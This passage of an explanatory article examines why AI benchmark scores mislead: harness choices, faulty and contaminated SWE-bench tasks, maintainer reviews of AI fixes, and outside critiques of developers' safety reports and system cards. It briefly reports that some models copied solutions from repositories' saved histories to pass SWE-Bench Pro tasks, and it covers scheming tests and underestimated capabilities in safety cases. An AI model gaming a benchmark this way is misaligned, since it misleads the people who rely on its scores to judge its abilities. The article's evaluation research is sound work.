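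OpenAI put the 99.9% on its launch page. Many people then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admits that it had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Strands Agents, a company that makes open-source software for building agents, has claimed an even larger effect. It reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. The company is promoting its own product, and the two scores are not directly comparable if it used the public games.

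ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives the fairest comparison between companies, and it now publishes both scores with labels. SWE-bench similarly has a main leaderboard that accepts any system and a separate one that compares the models themselves using only a command line. Epoch AI also recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial agents for finding out what the best systems can do. A safety reviewer has to know what those systems can do. A reviewer who saw only Astra's Standard score at low effort would have thought the model could get only 17.5%, when it could get 98%.

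## Audits of the benchmark tasks

A faulty task can also give a model a misleading score. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported that many tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected good fixes and that models had been trained on some of the answers. It stopped publishing scores on the benchmark, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro because many of its tasks were faulty too.

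### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI looked for faults in the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, twice as many as in the original 2024 screening, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the best programmer or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

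In 49 of the 138 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a particular way of writing the solution. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who made the change wrote a new function called "get_annotation". The issue doesn't mention that name, but the hidden tests start by importing the function by name. If a model gives its function a different name, the import fails and the tests never check the diagrams.

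In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for things the issue had not requested. For example, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called "nthroot_mod" that finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, for instance, x = 0 is a solution because 17 divides both 0⁵ and 289. The programmer who fixed this bug also dealt with two other issues in the same pull request. The task gives the model only the issue about the missing zero, but the model has to pass the tests for all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug correctly but failed the other tests.

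The remaining seven faulty tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI selected tasks that o3 had failed, so it was bound to find mostly faults that make models fail. A test that accepts a bad fix is more likely to belong to one of the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, which OpenAI did not audit. The 82 faults therefore don't show that scores on the whole benchmark were too low.

### The highest fair score

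If a model failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else, its score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best score any developer had published at the time was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5. By this calculation, a better model could have solved only about 13 more tasks. OpenAI had asked whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress of the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the calculation suggests that it was largely the benchmark.

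The faults also matter more as models improve. If a model fails every faulty task, the share of fair tasks it solves is its score divided by 0.836, the fraction of tasks that are fair. A score of 20% would hardly mislead a reviewer, since the model solves about 24% of the fair tasks, but a model that scores 75% solves about 90% of them.

But models have scored above the supposed limit of 83.6%. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out that spring, Anthropic reported 93.9%, or about 470 tasks. Even if the model passed all 418 tasks that OpenAI hadn't faulted, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 faulted ones. By 1 September, Vals AI, which tests other companies' models with one simple scaffold, had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, or 485 tasks, including at least 67 of the faulted ones.

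There are at least three possible explanations. The newer models may have seen more of the answers in training, they may have become better at guessing what a project's maintainers would do, or OpenAI's engineers may have been too quick to call a task nearly impossible. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is right. OpenAI's Olivia Watkins told Latent Space that the true ceiling on scores was "really hard to say". The podcast's host wrote that SWE-bench's original creators put it between 87% and 95%.

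Uncertainty about the highest achievable score makes a large difference when converting a score into an ability. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had a method for using SWE-bench Verified scores to estimate how long a task a model can complete half the time. The method gave 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The commenter had never published the method because, without knowing the highest achievable score, "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

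### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from popular public projects, and AI developers train their models on the code from those projects. OpenAI first noticed the effect of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them is a change to Django, a tool for building websites. The tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1, and included it in the solution.

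This is a mild form of contamination, because Django's release notes are public and a programmer familiar with the later version might have made the same choice. But a model that didn't know about the setting would almost certainly have failed, so in this case contamination offset the test's unfairness.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's identification number, description, correct solution and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from the other model, and could change its approach after each turn. Another model graded how much each answer revealed about the task. When an answer showed strong contamination, a further model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the examples they published.

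- GPT-5.2 received the identification number and part of the description of a Django task about logging in without a username. It produced the exact condition that the fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received the number and subject of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and function and quoted four lines of code and the comment above them.
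- Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of another Django task. It described the problem and reproduced the fix, with the correct line numbers.

The Claude example is weaker evidence than the other two. The fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so they were already in the Astropy code that anyone taking the test would see. Claude could have learned them from an old copy of the library without seeing the fix.

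OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so outsiders can't tell how much contamination raised any model's score. The 31 near-impossible tasks allow a rough estimate for GPT-5.2. If its advertised score of 80.0% covered all 500 tasks, it solved 400. Without those 31, it would have solved 369, or 73.8%. Contamination on those tasks therefore added at most 6.2 points, though it may have helped with others too.

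If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, GPT-5.2 would have solved 369 of the 418 fair ones, about 88%. Its advertised score could therefore have been too low overall, even though contamination had raised it. It would also have failed 49 fair tasks, leaving the benchmark more room to measure progress than would be expected from the 83.6% ceiling.

Anthropic ran a different check on Claude Mythos Preview, using a Claude model to compare every solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. The checker looked for signs such as copied comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If just one attempt by any model in the comparison looked memorised, Anthropic could remove the task for all of them.

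At its main setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement and said the model had made similar gains on private tests. It also acknowledged signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks.

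That conclusion seems reasonable, but it concerns the gap between two models, not the 93.9% figure. The check may also miss cases like "edit_only", where a model has learned one crucial name and writes the rest of the code itself.

### What the faults do to each use of a score

| Fault | Effect on the score | In an advertisement | In a safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject good fixes | Too low | Undersells the model | Can hide a dangerous ability |
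| Training data contains the answers, or tests accept bad fixes | Too high | Oversells the model | Can cause a false alarm, or give the developer a reason to dismiss a real one |

Unfair tests weaken a safety claim only if the claim depends on a low score. When OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium because it did well on SWE-bench Verified, unfair tests could only have made the evidence look weaker than it was. Anthropic, by contrast, relied on low scores on the hard subset of the longest tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 and needed more than half to pass. If four of the 24 tasks it failed had unfair tests, then without those four it would have scored

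21 / (45 − 4) ≈ 51%

and passed. OpenAI did not break down the faults by task length, but if they were as common among the longest tasks as in the whole benchmark, about seven of the 45 would be faulty.

In Vals AI's September table, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed all 45 of these tasks, so none of them has tests that are impossible to pass. Some may still have tests that a model can pass only by guessing or knowing a detail that the issue leaves out. All of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures, and most of Claude Opus 5's, were on tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had expected to take a person an hour or less. If difficulty were the main cause, the models would probably have failed more of the long tasks, so unfair tests are a likely reason for at least some of these remaining failures.

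Contamination is mainly a problem for advertising. OpenAI kept advertising scores on the benchmark for ten months after first calling it contaminated. The evidence it published in 2026 came from models released in late 2025, so it can't show how much contamination raised the earlier scores.

### Whether maintainers would accept the fixes

A fix can pass every test without being good enough to add to a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The fixes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

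They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had all accepted years earlier. This time they accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests were still not good enough to accept. The models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than with automatic grading (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for breaking other code. They rejected others for not solving the problem, which means that some of the benchmark's tests are too lax. OpenAI was unlikely to find those tests by auditing tasks that o3 had failed.

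If a model scores 70%, fewer than seven in ten of its fixes would be ready to use, but a safety reviewer shouldn't simply subtract 24 points from the score. METR noted that the models had one try and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review, and that better prompting could probably solve many of the problems. The people who reviewed the fixes also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on.

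METR's study also seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failed fix on only one task, which seems low if unfair tests are as common as OpenAI reported.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject working code, while METR checked whether they had rejected code that a maintainer would accept, which is a higher standard. If METR's sample drew on all five models, it also included failures by at least some models weaker than OpenAI's newest ones, and weaker models fail many fair tasks through their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, passed only 30 of the 95 tasks. If 16.4% of the 95 are faulty, those 16 or so tasks make up at most a quarter of the 65 it failed, and many of its attempts at them would have been wrong anyway. METR's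 sample was also small, and one case in 27 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. Its check is still a reason to suspect that OpenAI's figure exaggerates how often a model loses a point because of an unfair test.

### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, built by the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks. OpenAI questioned models about it in the same way and found less contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, partly to "ground AI safety discussions", as it explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

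The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong user published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was lax tests. In one task, users of a forum program should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so they never check this. A different task has tests that require a wrong answer. The programmers of a tool called flipt had accidentally made "is not one of" do the same thing as "is one of", and wrote tests to match. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark uses the old tests, so a model that writes the function correctly fails.

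The benchmark's creators had tried to prevent narrow tests by adding a list of requirements to each task. The LessWrong author found that the lists often included details that the tests didn't check, so a model could ignore them and still pass. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve concluded that SWE-Bench Pro had incorrectly graded roughly a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to look for faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, stopped using SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. Testers can prevent this kind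 of cheating by deleting everything after the original issue from a project's history, as Epoch AI does before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated each one by running its tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate check, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher and agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

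This time OpenAI also looked for lax tests. The engineers judged them to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The other faults were overly strict tests, vague instructions and misleading instructions, all of which tend to lower scores. A model that failed every task with one of these three faults and passed all the others would score about 75% by the engineers' count and 77% by the agents'. The best model had already scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the tasks with these faults.

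OpenAI warned that such flaws can give a false picture of a model's abilities, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If that argument depends on a model being bad at software engineering, and a third of the tests are broken, the model may be a much better software engineer than the argument assumes.

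### OpenAI as both auditor and competitor

OpenAI was judging a benchmark used to compare its own models with competitors' models. When it retired SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.5 on it. OpenAI also chose which tasks to audit, and its announcement described only a few of the 82 faulty ones.

But OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro did not obviously favour its own products. The host of the Latent Space podcast noted that OpenAI was well behind the leader on that benchmark and that even Google's Gemini 3 did better. OpenAI also criticised a benchmark that its own staff had created, and then retracted its recommendation of the replacement. Mia Glaese, who leads several of OpenAI's research teams, admitted on the podcast that three reviewers per task had perhaps been too few in 2024.

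The timing fits the earlier prediction that a company might discount a benchmark only once its models did well on it. Watkins's innocent explanation was that reviewers can find a fault much more easily when they can compare the tests with a strong model's best attempt. This is plausible, since it is hard to notice that a test rejects good code until someone writes such code.

Outsiders now broadly agree that the benchmark has serious faults, though not on how many. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, also found signs of memorisation. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks (25 to 50) contained errors, and its earlier review called the error rate "relatively low". OpenAI's figure of 82 is well above that range. In September 2026, Epoch AI labelled the benchmark "Flawed". By then, Vals AI had stopped running it on new models because the best ones were passing almost every task.

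## Outside reviews of the developers' reports

Several outsiders have gone through the developers' safety reports and asked whether the results support the conclusions. They make three complaints, which people often run together:

- Weak testing: the model would have scored higher with a better setup.
- Selective reporting: the developer left out a result or a comparison that would have changed how readers saw the score.
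- A missing argument: the developer doesn't explain why the score means that the model is safe.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20% of a set of research tasks, and concludes that the model can't automate research. An outsider who wants to prove that the testing was weak has to rerun the test and get a much higher score. Proving selective reporting requires finding out what the developer left out. But anyone who reads the report can see whether it is missing an argument that connects the score to the conclusion. Reviewers who work from published documents will therefore find missing arguments more often than any other problem, even if weak tests are just as common.

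### Missing arguments

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch reviewed safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the reports mostly don't explain how each company got from its scores to its conclusion, or what would have changed its mind. His companion website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, goes into more detail.

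His best examples come from biology and hacking. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to saturation. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its High threshold, without explaining why such scores weren't high enough. OpenAI also said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its deep research model had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what rate would be sufficient.

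Stein-Perlman said less about missing arguments on AI research, where scores were lower. If a model earns 18% of the marks for replicating papers, most readers will accept that it isn't an expert researcher. But he did raise the problem in July 2025, in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, after reading the product's system card. OpenAI had concluded that the agent was not dangerous in hacking or AI research, and he found it "very unclear" what results would have worried the company. OpenAI's earlier cards support his point. In them, OpenAI gave the same reason for not rating o3-mini and deep research High, although o3-mini scored 0% on its private coding test and deep research scored about 42%.

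Three researchers checked this more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025). They compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. For most of the tests, two researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled any differences. They sent each company's safety team a summary and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

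Of the 23 criteria in the researchers' summary, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one report, and seven were met by none. One of the seven was stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, which the researchers considered especially important when the developer has concluded that the risk is low. OpenAI could publish the "indicative thresholds" it already sets internally. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into an overall judgement.

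The scores apply only to chemistry and biology, and the researchers warned that reports on other risks might have different gaps. But the questions make sense for any benchmark, and the companies' reports on AI research can be held to the same ones:

| What STREAM asks for | The three chemistry and biology reports | The same companies' reports on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| An example question | None gave one | The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are public, but OpenAI PRs and Anthropic's own research tasks are not |
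| Full details of elicitation | None gave them | OpenAI often named the scaffold and the number of attempts; Anthropic described its setup for the hard subset only in general terms |
| The results that would have changed the conclusion | None stated them concretely | Anthropic published pass marks for some tests; OpenAI published none |

Anthropic does better than OpenAI on the last question as it applies to AI research, but it still has the problem of how to combine results. It had not said in advance what it would conclude if a model narrowly passed one test and narrowly failed another, as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

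### Weak testing

Meta provides the most extreme example in Stein-Perlman's review. It tested its models on hacking tasks, got low scores and concluded that the models weren't dangerous. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman added that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion was therefore right, although its test could not support it, so showing that a test was weak does not prove that a model is dangerous.

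His examples from AI research are the two large gaps described earlier. METR's score for an older Claude model was more than double Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind reported a much higher score once it allowed several attempts. He called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that outsiders couldn't do a systematic analysis with what the companies had published. His conclusion that reported abilities are "substantially—sometimes massively" weaker than the real ones is therefore a generalisation from a few cases, which show that large errors happen but not how often. Some outsiders who reran coding benchmarks got lower scores than the developer.

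A test can also mislead by being too easy. For the o3 report, OpenAI gave the model questions about problems in virology experiments and had it choose a single answer to each. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the questions, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The STREAM researchers suggested that the easier format may have limited both models' scores.

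A reviewer who saw only the two equal scores would have underestimated how quickly the models were improving. In the same report, o3 scored lower than o1 on PaperBench, and OpenAI didn't explain that result either. A safety test is worth checking when a new model does no better on it than an old one but does much better on everything else.

Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI had not tested ChatGPT agent for "autonomy", a model's ability to act independently, and found no sign that OpenAI was measuring it. OpenAI's plans for dealing with models that might act against their developers' wishes seemed to him to depend mainly on this ability. OpenAI had tested earlier models for a tendency to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals, but apparently did not test ChatGPT agent for it.

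He put this cautiously, because a test may be missing from a card even if someone ran it. OpenAI had abolished its Model Autonomy category three months earlier, which may have left autonomy without a regular place in the card. But if OpenAI wasn't measuring autonomy, that is a more serious problem than a clumsy scaffold. A company can allow for weak elicitation by adding a margin to a low score, but it can't do that without a score. Good results on PaperBench or OpenAI PRs wouldn't make up for the missing tests, since those two measure whether a model can do research tasks that someone has assigned to it.

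Even so, Stein-Perlman rated OpenAI's work on ChatGPT agent as about equal to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than any other AI company's.

Outsiders could judge weak testing more easily if developers described their elicitation in full. The STREAM researchers acknowledged that a company may have good reasons not to, since the details could help attackers or competitors. They suggested that the company instead share the details with an independent third party, who could publicly confirm that the testers had followed good practice.

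### Selective reporting

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from advertising. Chan, a safety researcher who works on model testing, compared the launch announcements for several leading models in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Asterisk magazine, July 2024). The article came out shortly before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it advertised a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. OpenAI had let GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, but compared its score with those of other models that hadn't done so. When tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI stated in a caption that GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, but readers could easily miss that the other models hadn't.

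Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus compared it with GPT-4 scores from March 2023, a year earlier. In a footnote, Anthropic noted that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4 and suggested that better prompts might be the reason. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that the higher scores came from GPT-4 Turbo, the newer version. GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both. Chan had used all of these models and still thought Claude was slightly better, so the advertised conclusion was probably right even though the comparison was unfair.

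He stressed that skewed comparisons may not be deliberate, because companies often update their models without publishing new scores, and even other labs struggle to find the right score.

Chan also described a case in which OpenAI's presentation made a danger look smaller. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan how to create a biological weapon, and divided the work into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Access to GPT-4 improved the experts' results at every stage. Chan wrote that the total improvement was statistically significant, but OpenAI reported no significant effect, because it had treated the stages as five separate tests.

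The choice matters because each test can give a false alarm. If a researcher runs five independent tests and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The usual correction for running five tests is to accept a 1% chance of a false positive on each, instead of 5%. This makes sense if a positive result on any one test would be announced as a discovery. Chan argued that OpenAI was asking only whether GPT-4 helped with the whole task, so it should have added up the scores from the stages and run one test.

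His objection seems right for a safety study, because a strict correction reduces false alarms but misses more real effects, and missing a real danger is usually the worse mistake. OpenAI's choices on GPT-4o's launch page and in the weapons study both fit the theory of two audiences. But Chan picked these two examples to illustrate an argument, and OpenAI used a standard correction that a careful statistician might choose without thinking about how the result would look.

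Safety reports contain milder kinds of selective reporting. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in chemistry and biology with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with human experts' results. When the STREAM researchers added human scores from other studies, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest, though on one of them the humans had taken a harder version. Writing about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that a set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic used the tests again in its Claude 4 report without repeating the warning.

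Other omissions concern the people who ran the tests. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine kinds of information, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. Some reports came from developers, including the cards for o1 and o3-mini, and others came from outside testers such as METR and the British and American government institutes.

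| Kind of information | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and computing power they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid, including conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about how the testers were chosen or about their contracts and conflicts of interest, and those three tended to describe the people hired for human comparisons rather than the main testing team. METR and the government institutes also scored zero on this, so the omission isn't limited to companies that sell models. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who design, write or work with evaluations. Some said that commercial pressure to release models quickly often conflicted with the time testers needed, so it is useful for a report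 to state how long they had.

These scores measure how fully a report describes the testing, so a report could get full marks for outside review by disclosing that there was none. The scores are also coarse, and a checklist is a poor way to detect an omission that nobody outside the company knows about. The cards for o1 and o3-mini got identical marks in every column. Yet in the o3-mini card OpenAI named the checkpoints it had used, whereas Mowshowitz had to learn from an employee's social media posts that o1's results came from an outdated checkpoint.

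### System cards from 2026

Stein-Perlman had not updated his websites since September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is the broadest review of more recent system cards. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published this edition in July and still listed it on its home page in December.

Its staff collected public documents on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including the cards for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, without fixed weights for the items of evidence. In risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four failed.

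The reviewers credited the three leaders with testing helpful-only models and using scaffolds. One praised Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, and the Index describes its elicitation as "strong". That differs sharply from Stein-Perlman's view of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier. Anthropic may well have improved, since it had evidently worked hard to get high scores from Claude Opus 4.5. But the reviewers didn't rerun any tests, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. xAI had published no results on AI research, which one reviewer listed among its "gaping holes".

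Differences between the tested and released checkpoints seem to be less of a problem than they were with o1. The Index records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released the version of their model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind changed its model after the tests but described the changes.

The reviewers also found that OpenAI's outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The delay matters more for AI research than for most other risks, such as weapon-building, where the harm comes after release. Staff may already have been using the model to speed up AI research for weeks before the testers finished. Only OpenAI disclosed this timing, so the other companies may do no better.

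To decide whether Claude Opus 4.7 had reached its threshold for AI research, Anthropic relied on a measure of how fast its models were improving and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who considered the model not close to replacing senior researchers. The clearest change from 2025 is that Anthropic did not use task-based tests in this decision, although it ran them. Better elicitation on benchmarks would not have affected the outcome. Outsiders now need to know how the officer reached that judgement, which is harder to publish than a pass mark.

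The reviewers complained that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They recommended that all the leading companies set measurable thresholds. This would supply part of the missing argument, but it would also give developers a target to stay under, as in the earlier example of scores bunching at 49. The STREAM researchers proposed that companies publish in advance which results would be worrying. This is more flexible, because companies could still revise their criteria.

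The reviewers' main finding, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Weaker commitments are bad for safety, but they also reduce the incentive to hide a model's abilities, since a company that won't have to stop has less to lose from a high score.

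Five of the companies answered the survey, including the three leaders. Mistral, the French company that came last, didn't answer, and told the news agency AFP that the Index doesn't suit its way of developing models, which is to let users download and modify them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some of the safeguards the Index assesses, but not for testing. A company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so Mistral has more reason than its rivals to test before release.

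The Index is better at showing what companies disclose than whether their tests are sound. Zvi Mowshowitz reads individual cards more closely. In November 2026 he was preparing a review of the card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, according to his *AI #195*.

### Which complaint has the most support

The missing argument is the best documented of the three. Stein-Perlman, the STREAM researchers and the Index's reviewers all found it in reports from several companies and more than one year, and anyone can confirm it by reading the cards. The finding is limited, though, because a company can be right about a model without explaining why. The companies were probably right about their models' AI research abilities in 2025, since the scores were low enough to leave a wide margin.

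There are fewer confirmed cases of weak testing, but they are more alarming because a second test showed that the published score was much too low. For AI research, the evidence is mainly METR's result, Google DeepMind's correction and o3-mini's failure to operate its tools. These cases show that developers have published scores that badly underestimated their models, but the companies disclose too little for anyone to estimate the typical error.

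There is strong evidence of selective reporting on launch pages, but much weaker evidence of it in safety reports. The reviewers found missing comparisons, vague wording and a dropped warning, but no case in which a developer had obtained a high score on an AI research test and withheld it. Outsiders would be unlikely to find such a case if one existed. OpenAI published o3-mini's 61% in the system card, which is evidence against a habit of withholding high scores, at least where a high score had little downside for the company.

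The missing argument also makes the other complaints harder to settle. Suppose a model scores 20% and an outsider shows that it could have scored 45%. The weak test changed the outcome if the developer had said it would worry at 40%, but not if it had said 80%. Without a stated threshold, critics and developers can argue indefinitely about whether a better scaffold would have mattered. Stein-Perlman thought it "should be easy" for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, whereas better elicitation takes more effort. Of the improvements reviewers have asked for, this explanation probably takes the least effort, so the slow progress on it is hard to blame on a shortage of time or computing power.

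### Reporting rules

Most of these reports began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers have started to require them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a reporting rule, which the Future of Life Institute sets out. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially changed version of an old one, it must publish summaries of

- its assessments of catastrophic risk, carried out under its own safety framework
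- the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework.

The rule should prevent a company from releasing a major model with no safety results, or from waiting three weeks to publish them, as OpenAI did with deep research. It also partly addresses the complaint in *Audit Cards* about missing context, since a developer has to say how much outsiders took part. But a summary can still leave out the scaffold, the number of attempts and any tests that went badly. The rule also does not require developers to give the score that would have changed their conclusion. Each company carries out its assessments under its own framework, so if the framework's threshold is vague, the assessment will be too.

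The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals more directly with weak testing. Signatories promise to run evaluations that are at least state of the art, with methods that suit the model and the risk. The evaluations should be reproducible and have both internal validity (the test measures what the testers think it does) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). A zero like o3-mini's on OpenAI PRs, which came mainly from the model's trouble using its tools, would be hard to defend under that standard as evidence about research ability.

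Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies in early 2025 and found that such guidance was rare. Only eight required or recommended that reports disclose how the testers were chosen and paid, and only two covered the testers' access and resources. The EU's rules, which the researchers assessed together with a draft of the Code, were among the few that covered everything on their list.

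Someone has to see a company's unpublished results to find the tests it kept quiet about, because written rules can't reveal them. The Illinois law requires independent audits, and OpenAI has agreed to let in "at least some form of embedded evaluators", outside testers who work within the company, as Zvi's *AI #197* reported in December 2026. Embedded evaluators could check all three complaints by rerunning a test with a better scaffold, comparing the published scores with the full set, and asking staff what result would have changed their decision. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators may publish what they find. The Index's reviewers had already criticised companies for disclosing little about how free outside testers are to publish, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI for paying some of their testers.

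## Measurements from real AI research work

Safety thresholds for AI research concern how much a model changes the pace of a company's work, which benchmarks can measure only indirectly. The best models were also running out of unsolved tasks on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures from their own research departments, such as how much code their models write and how often agents finish the tasks staff assign them.

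The companies announce these figures as progress, and Anthropic has also used at least one in a safety document. In March 2026, it asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic published the figure in *When AI builds itself*, an essay for the general public, and discussed the survey's method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

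### Faster training code

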